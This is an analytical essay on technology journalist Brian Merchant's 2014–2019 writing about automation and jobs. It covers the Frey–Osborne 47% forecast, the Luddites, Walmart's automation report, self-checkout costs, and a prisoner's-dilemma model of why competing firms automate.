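# Brian Merchant's journalism on automation and jobs before ChatGPT

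## Job-loss forecasts and Merchant's Motherboard articles of 2014

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who was writing about automation (the use of machines or software to do tasks that paid workers used to do) years before ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public. According to the short biography in Columbia Journalism Review's *Brian Merchant*, he was a senior editor at Motherboard, VICE's technology site, and later ran Automaton, a Gizmodo project on the human effects of automation. He also founded Automaton. By April 2023, when he appeared on Lehigh University's podcast ilLUminate (2023), he was writing a technology column for the Los Angeles Times and had a book about the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*, coming out that September. His early view of automation appears in a handful of articles. Two were published on Motherboard in 2014, one about a forecast of mass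 job loss and one about the Luddites. The others were published on Gizmodo in 2019 and cover Walmart, self-checkout and who decides to automate.

Both 2014 articles rely on a single figure. In September 2013, *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013), estimated that computers put about 47% of US employment at risk, and this estimate became much better known than the method behind it.

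### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks of each occupation and scores the abilities it requires. After merging entries to fit the official job statistics and dropping those without data, they had 702 occupations covering about 138 million jobs. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of these by hand, 1 for automatable and 0 for not, choosing only the occupations the group felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, given enough data.

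Frey and Osborne used a statistical model for the rest. They believed that handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative work, and social tasks such as negotiation or care would remain hard to automate for another decade or two. They chose nine O\*NET variables to represent these obstacles, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. The classifier, a Gaussian process that can fit curved as well as straight-line relationships, turns an occupation's nine values into a score *f*, which the logistic formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts into a probability. To test the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times with different splits. It averaged 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

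That is a good score, but it measures only how well the model reproduced the researchers' own judgements. Nobody could check those judgements, because most of the machines were not yet in wide use. Frey and Osborne acknowledged this and treated their labels as noisy guesses at a truth that would be known only once an occupation had actually been automated.

Finally, Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 as high-risk, those below 0.3 as low-risk, and the rest as medium-risk. They then added up the employment in each group and got 47% high, 19% medium, and 33% low. Because they assigned each occupation to a single group, the 47%, or about 65 million American jobs, includes everyone who works in an occupation with a probability of 0.71.

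The result is an exposure forecast, an estimate of how many jobs machines could technically take over. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, equipment prices, regulation, political resistance, and the possibility that a machine that takes over some of a worker's tasks frees the worker for others. They also counted only the jobs that technology might destroy, not those it might create. But a few pages before that disclaimer, they wrote that most transport and logistics workers, along with the bulk of office support staff, were "likely to be substituted by computer capital". They also suggested reading the probability scale as a rough timeline. A journalist could reasonably read these passages as predictions.

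Later researchers objected mainly to using occupations as the unit of analysis, because machines take over tasks, and two people with the same job title may do quite different work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* argues that occupations labelled high-risk often still include many tasks that are hard to automate. Its task-based estimate was 9% of jobs across 21 countries. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, a study for the OECD, used a survey of individual workers in 32 countries and estimated that 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%. According to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), that was more than 66 million workers, and another 32% of jobs had a probability between 50% and 70%. In the United States, the share above 70% was 10%, according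 to Hyee in *Technological change and the labour market*.

Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimate of 10% partly refutes Frey and Osborne's 47%. It corrects how the earlier estimate calculated risk by occupation, but it builds on the same expert assessment of what machines can do and does not test that assessment. Both figures are forecasts of exposure to automation.

Later employment data help somewhat in judging both. Hyee describes a follow-up covering 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, which found that employment grew in every country, and no more slowly in those with more high-risk work. Within countries, employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the less risky half. The ranking of occupations by risk held up better than the fear that total employment would fall. The data end before generative AI, and Hyee points out that AI can now do some of the abstract, non-routine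 work that economists used to think it couldn't.

### "The Rich and Their Robots"

Merchant wrote about the 47% figure within months. In "The Rich and Their Robots Are About to Make Half the World's Jobs Disappear", which Vice published in January 2014, he paired it with a statistic that the charity Oxfam had released that week for the World Economic Forum in Davos. Oxfam had calculated that the 85 richest people in the world owned as much as the poorest half of humanity, about $1.64 trillion. Merchant thought the two statistics together pointed to a dystopia.

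Merchant argued that when companies bring in machines to save money, workers lose their jobs and the income they used to earn goes to people higher up. New jobs had replaced the old ones in earlier waves of technology, but he doubted that this would happen again, because the service sector could absorb only so many former factory workers and the new industries hired so few. Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook were together worth over $1 trillion but employed 150,000 people. He cited The Economist to support his claim that owners were pulling ahead. It reported that labour's share of world output had fallen from 64% to 59% in three decades, while the top 1% of Americans had increased their share of national income from around 9% in the 1970s to 22%. He concluded that "radical income redistribution" was probably in order, perhaps even a minimum guaranteed income.

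The argument about distribution is better supported than the argument about jobs, because the income shares measure something that had already happened. The link to robots is still an assumption. Oxfam's figure records how much 85 people owned but not how they acquired it, and Merchant offered no evidence that their wealth came from automation rather than finance, trade or tax policy.

Merchant wrote that 47% of all the jobs in the world were "likely to be automated" within twenty years, but Frey and Osborne had studied only American occupations and American employment in 2010. Extending the figure to the whole world matters because the first caveat they list is that firms may adopt labour-saving machines only where cheap labour is scarce or equipment is relatively cheap. Most of the world's workers earn far less than Americans do, so low wages alone may keep a person in Dhaka doing a task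 that a machine could do in Ohio. Merchant also changed "potentially automatable" to "likely", and replaced an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", with a deadline of twenty years.

Merchant treated the job losses as settled and only the response as open. People would have to push for "policy adjustments that adapt to our mechanized world", he wrote. This comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. He was not entirely a determinist, since he also wrote that the rich and their corporations were building the robots and would keep the proceeds. But nowhere in the article does he describe a company deciding whether to install a machine, which one to install, or what to do with the people it displaces.

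### The Luddites as "labor strategists"

Merchant spent much of Labor Day 2014 reading about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s to resist employers' use of them to cut pay and skilled work. "You've Got Luddites All Wrong", which Motherboard published that September, begins with the modern use of "Luddite" as an insult. Newspapers were applying the word to parents worried about the internet, opponents of fracking and people who did not want to pay by phone. Merchant argued that these uses had little to do with the historical movement. It spread from Nottingham to Yorkshire and beyond under the name of a probably fictional leader, Ned Ludd, and the government sent 12,000 troops to put it down.

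"The Luddites weren't technophobes," Merchant wrote. "They were labor strategists." He supported this by quoting scholars. The historian Eric Hobsbawm had called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The sociologist Raymond Boudon, following Lewis Coser, explained why it could work better than a strike. The authorities were suppressing trade unions, and an employer could replace strikers with unemployed workers, but a wrecked machine stopped the factory no matter who was willing to work. Boudon added that the workers often destroyed only the machines that turned out faulty goods, which is hard to explain as fear of machinery. Merchant also quoted the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's judgement that Luddism was "neither mindless, nor completely irrational, nor completely unsuccessful". He acknowledged that in the end the more radical Luddites resorted to assassination attempts, and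 public opinion turned against them.

Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, supports this reading in an account hosted by Murray State University, noting that workshops were scattered across different regions, which made large strikes impractical. But he also holds that the main threats to these workers were wartime trade bans, which had closed their foreign markets, and famine, which had raised food prices, rather than machines. They attacked machines because those were within reach. This broadly fits the idea of bargaining, but it makes 1811 a weaker precedent for the present, because men who broke frames partly over the price of bread were not simply reacting to automation.

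Merchant wanted the precedent. "Nearly half the world's jobs are poised to fall to automation, remember," he wrote towards the end, repeating January's version of the Oxford figure with both of its errors. He takes this strongly deterministic forecast for granted, which is at odds with his complaint a few paragraphs earlier that people use "Luddite" to mock anyone who disputes "technological determination".

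### Were the Luddites wrong about jobs?

James Bessen, a researcher at Boston University's law school, had already published the best-known argument against the Luddites in Slate in 2013. Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong* reproduces its central passage. During the nineteenth century, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and the number of textile jobs quadrupled.

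Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, later set out the mechanism. The number of textile jobs equals the amount of cloth people buy divided by the amount each worker makes. If competition passes productivity gains on as lower prices, a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%, so jobs increase when ε is above 1. In American cotton textiles, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century and consumption a hundredfold, so the industry needed a little over three times the labour. But ε falls as people's wardrobes fill, because people who already have plenty of clothes mostly don't buy more when prices drop. The US broadwoven textile industry went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports accounted for some of the later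 losses. On Bessen's own model, then, weaving jobs grew because there was a great deal of unmet demand for cloth, and productivity gains can reduce employment in an industry without such demand.

The journalist Kevin Drum had objected on more general grounds as soon as the Slate article came out. In Mother Jones' *Yes, Luddites Were Wrong. So Was Thomas Malthus* (2013), Drum pointed out that Malthus had failed to see that mechanical power was different from what came before it. Drum thought that repeated false alarms about machines should make people hesitate, but cannot show whether the next alarm is false.

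Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, find that real wages for British cotton weavers did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of the country's largest industries. In 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers. By 1820 they earned 25% less, and their real wages had fallen to about a quarter of their peak, according to MIT Stone Center's summary of that research, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Hundreds of thousands still kept working at their looms. The factories were not growing fast enough to hire many of them, factory conditions were bad, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Hand-spinning had collapsed earlier, and on a larger scale. *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, in Past & Present, estimates that it had employed 8% of the British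 population and finds that unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s.

This is consistent with Bessen's count, since weavers in 1815 could be ruined even though the century's total included mill jobs that existed by 1880. The evidence applies imperfectly to Merchant's subjects, because the Luddites of Nottinghamshire were mostly knitters and those of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth, but it makes their expectations look reasonable. It is less clear how the average worker fared. Frey and Osborne cite one estimate that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850 and another that working-class living standards rose by less than 15% in the hundred years to 1870.

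Gyges argues in *Against the Luddites* that the Luddites do not deserve sympathy, calling the movement "a violent defense of guild privilege, male supremacy, and craft hierarchy". The Yorkshire cloth-finishers served seven-year apprenticeships and wanted Parliament to keep enforcing them. The Nottinghamshire knitters objected to "colts", workers who had not completed an apprenticeship. The movement never numbered more than a couple of thousand people in an industry of a million. The new machines opened the work to people the old rules had shut out, including women.

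Much of Gyges's account is sound, and Merchant's article doesn't mention any of it. But the worst of the evidence concerns people other than the Luddites. The beatings of women that Gyges describes took place in and around Glasgow, among Scottish spinners and weavers, and Gyges ties them to the Luddites only by treating the skilled textile trades as one culture. The English craftsmen of the 1810s were not powerful incumbents either. Frey and Osborne, who are unsympathetic to the guilds, write that British craft guilds had lost most of their political influence by 1688. And men who defend a privileged trade can still be strategists. Gyges's account does weaken Merchant's closing suggestion that anyone who might lose a livelihood to a machine could be a Luddite, since many such people in 1812 would have been colts.

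Gyges also quotes Marx, who wrote that it took workers time and experience to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital". Merchant credited the Luddites with having grasped that distinction, but in 2014 he did not yet apply it to his own day. He wrote about owners who gain and workers who resist, but in his sentences about the present, "robots and algorithms" usurp people's employment, a way of talking he would admit to in 2019. He did not treat automation as a decision that somebody could have made differently, and his remedies all came after the fact: a guaranteed income, or "good policies to smooth the road ahead".

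Merchant's 47% figure comes from Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment," which recounts how William Lee invented a stocking frame in 1589 and took it to London to seek a patent. The frame was a knitting machine of the kind Nottingham's Luddites would later break. Elizabeth I refused the patent, saying the machine would make beggars of her subjects. Frey and Osborne use the story to show that whether a society adopts a machine depends largely on who holds power in it.

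## Two Gizmodo cases from early 2019, Walmart and self-checkout

By early 2019 Merchant was writing about particular companies and the machines they bought. In February he criticised Walmart for a report it had just published on the future of work, and in March he wrote about self-checkout kiosks.

### Walmart's six recommendations

Walmart's *America at Work* (2019) is a guide for local officials on how to prepare for automation. Using data from the consultancy McKinsey, Walmart described more than 3,000 US counties by characteristics such as industry, education and poverty. It then used hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar cases together, to divide the counties into eight types, from "Urban Centers and Core Suburbs" to "Distressed Americana". It also forecast each county's exposure, the share of paid working time that existing technology could take over. Exposure ranged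 from 32% in Washington, DC, to 62% in Jerauld County, South Dakota, though more than half of counties fell between 42% and 44%. Walmart was calmer about such figures than Merchant had been about the 47% in 2014. It expected automation to change jobs rather than eliminate them, because technology could fully automate only 5% of occupations.

Walmart recommended six responses: attracting investment and new jobs, retraining workers, helping them move between places and employers, building infrastructure such as public transport, updating the social safety net, and strengthening schools. Updating the safety net could include "portable benefits", which gig workers keep from one job to the next.

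In Gizmodo's *World's Largest Retailer Seeks Corporate Welfare in the Age of Automation*, Merchant argued that Walmart was asking the public to pay for the effects of its own automation. Walmart wrote that automation was reshaping work across America. Merchant thought it should have called automation "a corporate strategy we, Walmart, have embraced", because its managers were buying self-checkout machines, mop robots, stock-tracking systems and conveyor belts that sort goods. A mayor who believes automation is inevitable may well spend public money on retraining. Walmart would then get trained workers, and customers who could still afford to shop there, while keeping what it saved on wages. Merchant pointed out that Walmart had not offered its workers any of those savings, for example through shorter hours or better benefits.

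Merchant conceded that some of the proposals were "undeniably good things that the government really should do". He objected to Walmart's reasons for making them, but he went further than his evidence when he wrote that Walmart was trying to justify making its jobs worse and moving its wage and benefit costs onto the public. Walmart did admit in its press release, *Automation is Reshaping Work Across America* (2019), that the research served "the needs of our business", but that is ordinary self-interest and not proof of such a plan. Walmart also expected more of employers than Merchant's summary suggests. It praised Marathon Petroleum for funding scholarships and internships at a university in Findlay, Ohio, and pointed to 35,000 personal shopper jobs that its online grocery service had created in three years.

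Walmart responded in a statement that Merchant added to the article. It said it had invested $4 billion over four years in higher wages, training and education, and had trained more than 750,000 workers at its academies. This answers the charge that it was leaving the whole bill to the state. But Walmart employed more than a million people in the United States, so $4 billion comes to less than $1,000 per worker a year, including pay rises. The company did not say how much went to people whose jobs it was automating. Its spokesperson also spoke of preparing for "this changing nature of work", the kind of wording Merchant had objected to.

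The National Association of Counties (NACo), which Walmart had consulted on the report, accepted the premise. When it announced a partnership with Walmart, NACo wrote that it was "not surprising" to find the leading retailer discussing investments in the workforce "in the face of technological change". Merchant expected worried officials to react this way, but the announcement doesn't show that any county spent money as a result.

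### "Shitty automation"

Merchant introduced the term "shitty automation" in his Gizmodo article on self-checkout, for systems that companies install to cut labour costs and that make things worse for the people who use them. Automated phone menus are another of his examples. Dishwashers, cash machines and factory robots don't count, because they make a task easier. Vendors can sell shitty automation just by persuading executives that it will save money, because the executives don't have to use it.

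Merchant saw self-checkout as the latest step in a century of shops handing work to their customers. In the early 1900s, American grocery shoppers gave a list to a clerk, who fetched the goods. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened Piggly Wiggly, where shoppers fetched their own. The store needed fewer clerks, and it advertised self-service as leaving women "free to choose for themselves". Other grocers copied it over the next few decades. In 1937 Saunders tried Keedoozle, an automated grocery with self-checkout. It failed, partly because the technology rarely worked properly and staff constantly had to help customers.

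Piggly Wiggly doesn't quite fit the story. Saunders moved work onto shoppers to cut costs, just as stores do with self-checkout, but few people today would want to wait while a clerk picks out their groceries. Shoppers may be happy to do the work if they get something for it, such as more choice or lower prices.

Merchant dated the return of self-checkout to around 2000, when large chains were buying it. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) traces the first machines to Kroger stores in Atlanta in 1986. Merchant took the vendors' promises from a 2009 study by the sociologist Christopher Andrews. NCR charged about $30,000 per lane and claimed each would pay for itself in 12 to 18 months. Optimal Robotics claimed four kiosks with one attendant needed about 150 fewer hours of labour a week than ordinary checkouts. The vendors also promised shorter lines, but according to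 Andrews their main selling point was lower labour costs.

### The attendant's job

Merchant relied on Alexandra Mateescu, an ethnographer he interviewed, for his account of what happened after stores installed self-checkout. Mateescu and Madeleine Clare Elish had talked to cashiers, attendants and managers at supermarkets in the Los Angeles area for Data & Society's *AI in Context* (2019). Stores removed some staffed checkouts to make room for the kiosks, and managers preferred to put their most experienced cashiers in charge of them. An attendant named Lisa hated working the side with six machines instead of four. Shoppers who got stuck usually froze instead of asking for help, so she had to keep watching their body language. Attendants also watched for theft, and some had taught themselves to repair the machines because managers were reluctant to call a technician.

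Higher management typically gave each store a quota for the share of shoppers using self-checkout, and workers complained that it kept going up. One store was aiming for 30%. Some cashiers believed that managers deliberately understaffed the regular checkouts so that long lines would push shoppers towards the machines. A store manager told the researchers that the kiosks freed a cashier for other work in the store. Mateescu told Merchant that this was possible, but that an employer could just as well cut hours. Merchant added that, while Walmart was firing its greeters, a spokesperson had assured him after his February article that the company's workers would move into jobs needing a "human touch".

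The interviews are good evidence of what the work was like but weaker evidence of why stores were short-staffed, since cashiers could see the lines without knowing the managers' reasoning. The sample was also small, and a local branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers union helped the researchers.

Larger surveys support the complaint about staffing. Eom and Schneider analysed answers from 14,778 workers at large US retail and food chains. In stores with self-checkout, 61% said there were often or always too few people to get the work done, compared with 52% in stores without it, after adjusting for differences in the workers and their jobs. This doesn't prove that kiosks cause understaffing, because chains that keep staffing low may also be more likely to buy them. Understaffing also varies widely among chains that use self-checkout. At Target, 45% of workers said their store was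 always understaffed, compared with 22% at Costco, so managers evidently have some choice.

Self-checkout attendants think they have too many machines to watch. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *ECR Retail Loss report offers insights into realities of managing self-checkout* (2022) describes a survey of more than 6,000 workers in America, Australia and Europe. Most of them usually supervised the machines alone, and 38% were responsible for seven or more, although 84% thought six should be the limit.

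Merchant connected this extra work to "fauxtomation", Astra Taylor's word for supposed automation that hides human work or shifts it to others. In "The Automation Charade", Taylor argues that people who mistake it for real automation overrate the machine and fail to value the workers behind it. Merchant used the word more loosely, for cases where a company cuts hours or pay in the name of automation, whether or not the machine can do the job. Taylor's sense fits the attendant better than the shopper, because shoppers know they are scanning the groceries themselves.

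### Do the machines pay for themselves?

Merchant suspected that self-checkout might lose money once a chain counted theft and the hours its staff spent keeping the machines going. He cited one study in which 20% of users admitted stealing and another that found losses of 4%, twice the rate at ordinary checkouts. The 4% probably comes from a University of Leicester study of nearly 12 million shopping trips in Britain. ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity* describes that study, which was about mobile scanning technology, so the figure may not apply to kiosks alone. But Mateescu told Merchant that the machines did work for retailers "up to a point", because supermarket margins are so thin that even a small saving can justify keeping them. Chains had also already spent money on the machines and had little left to replace them.

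A rough calculation from the vendors' own figures matches NCR's claim. Four lanes at $30,000 each cost $120,000. Saving 150 hours a week adds up to 7,800 hours a year, worth $78,000 at $10 an hour or $117,000 at $15. The store would recover its money in about 18 months at the lower wage and about 12 months at the higher one. The match is weak evidence, because the price and the hours come from different vendors and the wages are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out maintenance and software.

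Suppose the store sells $10 million of groceries a year, $3 million of it through the kiosks. On Merchant's figures, kiosks lose an extra 2% of sales, or $60,000 a year. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives a loss rate of 3.5% to 4% for self-checkout and under 1% for cashiers. An extra 3% would cost the store $90,000 a year.

More recent evidence suggests a much smaller loss. In 2026 the criminologist Matt Hopkins reported on 39 retailers and found that total store losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after self-checkout arrived, according to the University of Leicester. Wallstreet-online's *New Report Reveals the Extent of Losses from Self-Checkout* gives an industry estimate that grocers normally lose about 0.67% of sales. At that rate, the store in this example would already have been losing $67,000 a year, and the kiosks would add about $15,000.

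| Extra losses | Cost per year | Payback at $10 an hour | Payback at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 22% rise in total store losses | about $15,000 | 23 months | 14 months |
| 2% of kiosk sales | $60,000 | 80 months | 25 months |
| 3% of kiosk sales | $90,000 | never | 53 months |

The 22% figure is the best one to use because it measures what happened in stores that installed the machines. Hopkins also found that losses were 33% higher in stores with self-checkout than in comparable stores without it, as Retail Customer Experience's *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026) reports. Using 33% would lengthen the payback at $10 an hour only to about 26 months. So Merchant was probably wrong to suspect that self-checkout loses money for a typical store, though it could at a store with low wages and a lot of theft. Mateescu's explanation fits the evidence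 better, and if anything understates the profit.

### So-so technologies

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that can be profitable for a store without being much of an improvement. In their account, automation takes tasks away from workers, which reduces the demand for labour. If it also makes production much cheaper, companies sell more and need more people for the tasks that remain. So-so technologies displace workers but save too little money to create much of this new demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about them than about brilliant machines.

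The power looms in Bessen's account cut costs so much that people bought far more cloth. Self-checkout saves too little to have that effect. Even if the store in the example passed the full $117,000 on to its customers, its prices would fall by only about 1.2%, and people would hardly eat more. Acemoglu called self-checkout "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device" in MIT News' *Study: Automation drives income inequality*.

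An MIT task force disagreed slightly. According to Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, the task force argued that kiosks probably raise productivity somewhat, since firms would otherwise have kept their cashiers. But this doesn't follow if productivity includes the shopper's time, because a store saves money when an unpaid customer does the scanning, even if the customer takes longer than a cashier would.

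Merchant objects to automation that is unpleasant to use, while the economists object to automation that saves little relative to the work it takes away. A kiosk that never made a mistake could still be a "so-so technology", even though it would no longer be "shitty automation".

### Shoppers who like self-checkout

Merchant wrote that he had never got through a grocery store self-checkout without calling an employee over, and he assumed that shoppers in general didn't want the machines. Smith (2023), in *Self-Checkout Game Theory*, quoted this complaint and disagreed. Smith liked being able to buy embarrassing things without a cashier seeing them and to avoid conversation when ill or in a hurry. His wife preferred to bag her own groceries so the eggs didn't get crushed. He thought self-checkout suited small, simple purchases and that stores should offer both options. D'Innocenzio (2023),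 in *Self-checkout technology faces a reckoning*, spoke to a woman with a degenerative disease who uses a walker and finds shopping easier with a handheld scanner.

Self-checkout has become common. In a survey of food retailers that D'Innocenzio cites, 96% offered it, and it handled 30% of transactions in 2021, almost double the share in 2018. In the 2026 study, it handled 54% of transactions in the stores that had it. The University of Leicester concluded that self-checkout is now customers' preferred way to pay.

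That conclusion needs more than usage figures. If a store has eight kiosks open and one cashier, many people will use a kiosk whether they like it or not, and the cashiers in Mateescu and Elish's study thought managers were counting on this. Asking shoppers gives somewhat better evidence. In a survey by Service Management Group (2024), 62% said they used self-checkout every time or most times they bought groceries. People shopping in retail stores gave speed as their main reason for using it. These answers are hard to reconcile with Merchant's view that self-checkout serves no one, but shoppers would also give them if the staffed lines were too long.

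Some retailers have cut back on self-checkout. The British chain Booths removed the machines from most of its stores after customers complained, and Target began limiting some kiosks to ten items. Walmart took them out of three stores in Albuquerque in 2023, but D'Innocenzio reported that it was still adding more than it removed. Eom and Schneider report further cuts by Walmart, Safeway and Dollar General over the following year. Retailers had cut back before, as IKEA did in 2012, and there is no sign of a general withdrawal in the 54% figure from the 2026 study.

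Most retailers are trying to reduce their losses instead. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss, the industry group that commissioned the 2026 study, told The Grocer that most of the loss comes from "ordinary people making everyday mistakes". He may be right, but the retailers in the study estimated theft's share at anywhere from 6% to 80%, so they don't really know. On-screen prompts to check or rescan an item work well, and customers correct themselves more than 80% of the time. Hopkins also recommends having staff actively supervise the kiosks, although every extra hour of supervision reduces the 150 hours a week that Optimal Robotics said a store would save.

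## Merchant's argument of mid-2019 that managers, not robots, eliminate jobs

After writing about Walmart and self-checkout, Merchant criticised the phrase "robots are coming for your job", which journalists and economists used for automation in general. Gizmodo published his article "'Robots' Are Not 'Coming for Your Job'—Management Is" in mid-2019, and merbs (2019), a user of the technology forum Slashdot, quoted it on 1 June in *'Robots' Are Not 'Coming For Your Job'*. Merchant wrote that he had spent months reading think-tank papers, news stories and opinion pieces about automation, and had finally had enough because so many of them reached the same conclusion in nearly the same words.

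### The argument step by step

1. Robots are not agents. No machine looks for work, applies for a job or plots to take one.
2. Managers decide to automate, most often to spend less on labour.
3. People who say that "robots are coming for your job" leave the managers out, and so hide the fact that somebody made a decision.
4. If nobody decided, then nobody is to blame, and workers can only brace for the impact.
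5. Once people see that automation is a decision, they can ask whether a particular machine is worth having, and fight it if it isn't.

Merchant wrote that, in practice, the usual phrase tends to mean that a chief executive wants to cut the operating budget by 15% and has just heard a sales pitch for software that can supposedly do the work of thirty people in accounts payable. He thought the phrase also encouraged "shitty automation", because executives who believe that robots are coming anyway want to adopt them early.

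Merchant's argument depends on the claims that managers automate mainly to cut labour costs and that saying robots take jobs makes people more passive.

### Headlines, forecasters and Davos

Merchant listed headlines from CNN, the Wall Street Journal, Wired, the New York Times, VICE and Gizmodo about robots stealing, wanting or coming for jobs. He had worked for VICE and Gizmodo, and he admitted, "Hell, I've done it myself". He wrote that this phrasing was convenient, faintly ominous and good for clicks, and that he wanted to end its use rather than scold anyone for it.

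His main example was a Wall Street Journal article by Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Muro began by describing factory work and truck driving as "genuinely threatened by robots or artificial intelligence", and Merchant complained that Muro never mentioned how the robots got there. Merchant found the same language at the World Economic Forum, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Their remedies, much like Walmart's, were mostly education and modest public support for retraining. Even Andrew Yang, who was running for president on the issue of automation, had tweeted that robots would take the jobs of "a lot of" today's children.

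Merchant also pointed out that Brookings receives money from the Ford Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation, and he linked both to companies that were automating their workforces. The Ford link is weak, since the foundation sold its last shares in the carmaker in the 1970s. A think tank's funding is a reason to check its data and methods, but it doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong. Merchant didn't show that donors had affected Muro's wording. As a journalist, Merchant had used the same phrase to attract readers, and Muro may just as well have used it for that reason or out of habit.

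The examples show that the phrase was common, but Merchant cited no evidence of its effect on readers. Yang is an awkward case for him because Yang used such language while campaigning for the government to act. Another is *The Robots Are Coming for Our Jobs* (Chen, 2019), an article published in The Nation that November. Despite its headline, the article is about bosses who exploit technology and unions that bargain over it, so readers can evidently encounter the phrase and still learn that employers choose to bring in the robots.

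Merchant had better evidence about motives. He cited the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who had spent a week among executives at Davos that January. Roose's column, *The Hidden Automation Agenda of the Davos Elite* (reprinted by ZNetwork), reported that executives expressed worry about workers in public but were racing to automate in private. Mohit Joshi, the president of the technology firm Infosys, said that clients who used to aim to cut their workforce by 5 to 10% were now asking why they couldn't manage with 1% of their people. Infosys sells automation, so Joshi had a reason to make demand sound strong. But Roose also noted that several executives refused to say how much they had saved by automating jobs, and none would say publicly that replacing workers was their ultimate goal.

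Roose had already made the central point of Merchant's article. He wrote that executives talked about automation as if it were a hurricane or a heat wave, when it was "still a choice". Merchant added that the wording used to describe automation, including his own, helped executives talk that way.

### Do managers have a choice?

Merchant conceded that managers may feel they have no choice but to automate, because they answer to shareholders, boards and bosses, and because the economic system rewards them for it. He also acknowledged that the machine sometimes does obviously better work than the person, and that some managers want to improve efficiency, operations or safety rather than cut the payroll. He wrote that robots are not agents "at this particular point in time", which leaves open whether they could become agents later. But he insisted that managers who automate under pressure are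 still making a decision.

Merchant's list of pressures leaves out competitors. *The Robots are Not Coming* (2019), a sympathetic blog post, added them when it summarised his argument. In a comment on Boing Boing's *Stop saying "robots are coming for your job"* (2019), which took up Merchant's point, one reader objected that your boss doesn't want to replace you with a robot but "has to". Katy George, a senior partner at McKinsey, had told Roose much the same about companies that hold back from automating: "They will be disrupted if they don't."

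An invented example shows how strong this objection is. Two rival grocery stores, A and B, each decide whether to replace most of their cashiers with machines. A store that automates alone can cut its prices and take customers from the other. If both automate, neither wins customers, price competition passes the savings on to shoppers, and both stores still have to pay for the machines. Their yearly profits might look like this:

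| | B keeps its cashiers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its cashiers** | A: $100,000; B: $100,000 | A: $60,000; B: $130,000 |
| **A automates** | A: $130,000; B: $60,000 | A: $80,000; B: $80,000 |

If B keeps its cashiers, A earns $130,000 when its manager automates and $100,000 when he or she doesn't. If B automates, those figures fall to $80,000 and $60,000. A's manager therefore automates regardless of what B does, and B's manager reasons the same way. Both stores end up earning $80,000, although each would have earned $100,000 if neither had automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

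Store A's manager still makes a decision, as Merchant said. But a kinder manager would lose the store $20,000 a year, and some of its cashiers might lose their jobs anyway as customers left for store B. Shaming individual managers won't help much in a market like this.

### Changing the payoffs

A government can change the numbers in the table. Suppose it taxes each store $40,000 a year for automating. If B keeps its cashiers, A now earns $90,000 by automating and $100,000 by not automating. If B automates, A earns $40,000 by automating and $60,000 by not automating. Both managers now keep their cashiers, out of the same self-interest that made them automate before. A tax of $10,000 would not change their decisions, because automating would still earn more in either case.

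A law or union contract that made automation equally expensive could do the same, provided it covered both stores. If it covered only A, B would automate and A would be left with $60,000. Competition can therefore force a single firm to automate even when society as a whole could choose not to.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) get a similar result in *The AI Layoff Trap* from a model with any number of identical firms. The firms lose sales because laid-off workers have less to spend. For example, if a worker costs $100 a day and a machine does the same task for $30, a firm saves *s* = $70 by automating. If the worker finds other income worth 30% of the lost wage and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's goods, the industry loses *ℓ* = $35 in sales. The firm shares that loss with its competitors, so if there are *N* = 7 firms, it bears only *ℓ*/*N*, or $5.

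In the model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last. A firm keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs it *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, which is $65. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at *s* − *ℓ*, or $35. Acting separately, they automate nearly twice as many tasks and all earn less. A tax of *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) per automated task, here $30, makes each firm stop where the group would.

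Other policies don't work as well in the model. A tax on profits takes the same share whatever the firm does, so it doesn't affect the decision to automate. A universal basic income, close to the remedy Merchant suggested in 2014, would support people but wouldn't change firms' reasons to automate. Severance pay narrows the gap by making automation more expensive and giving laid-off workers money to spend. But workers who bargain with their own employer can't bargain over the sales its rivals lose. The firms could agree to automate less, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

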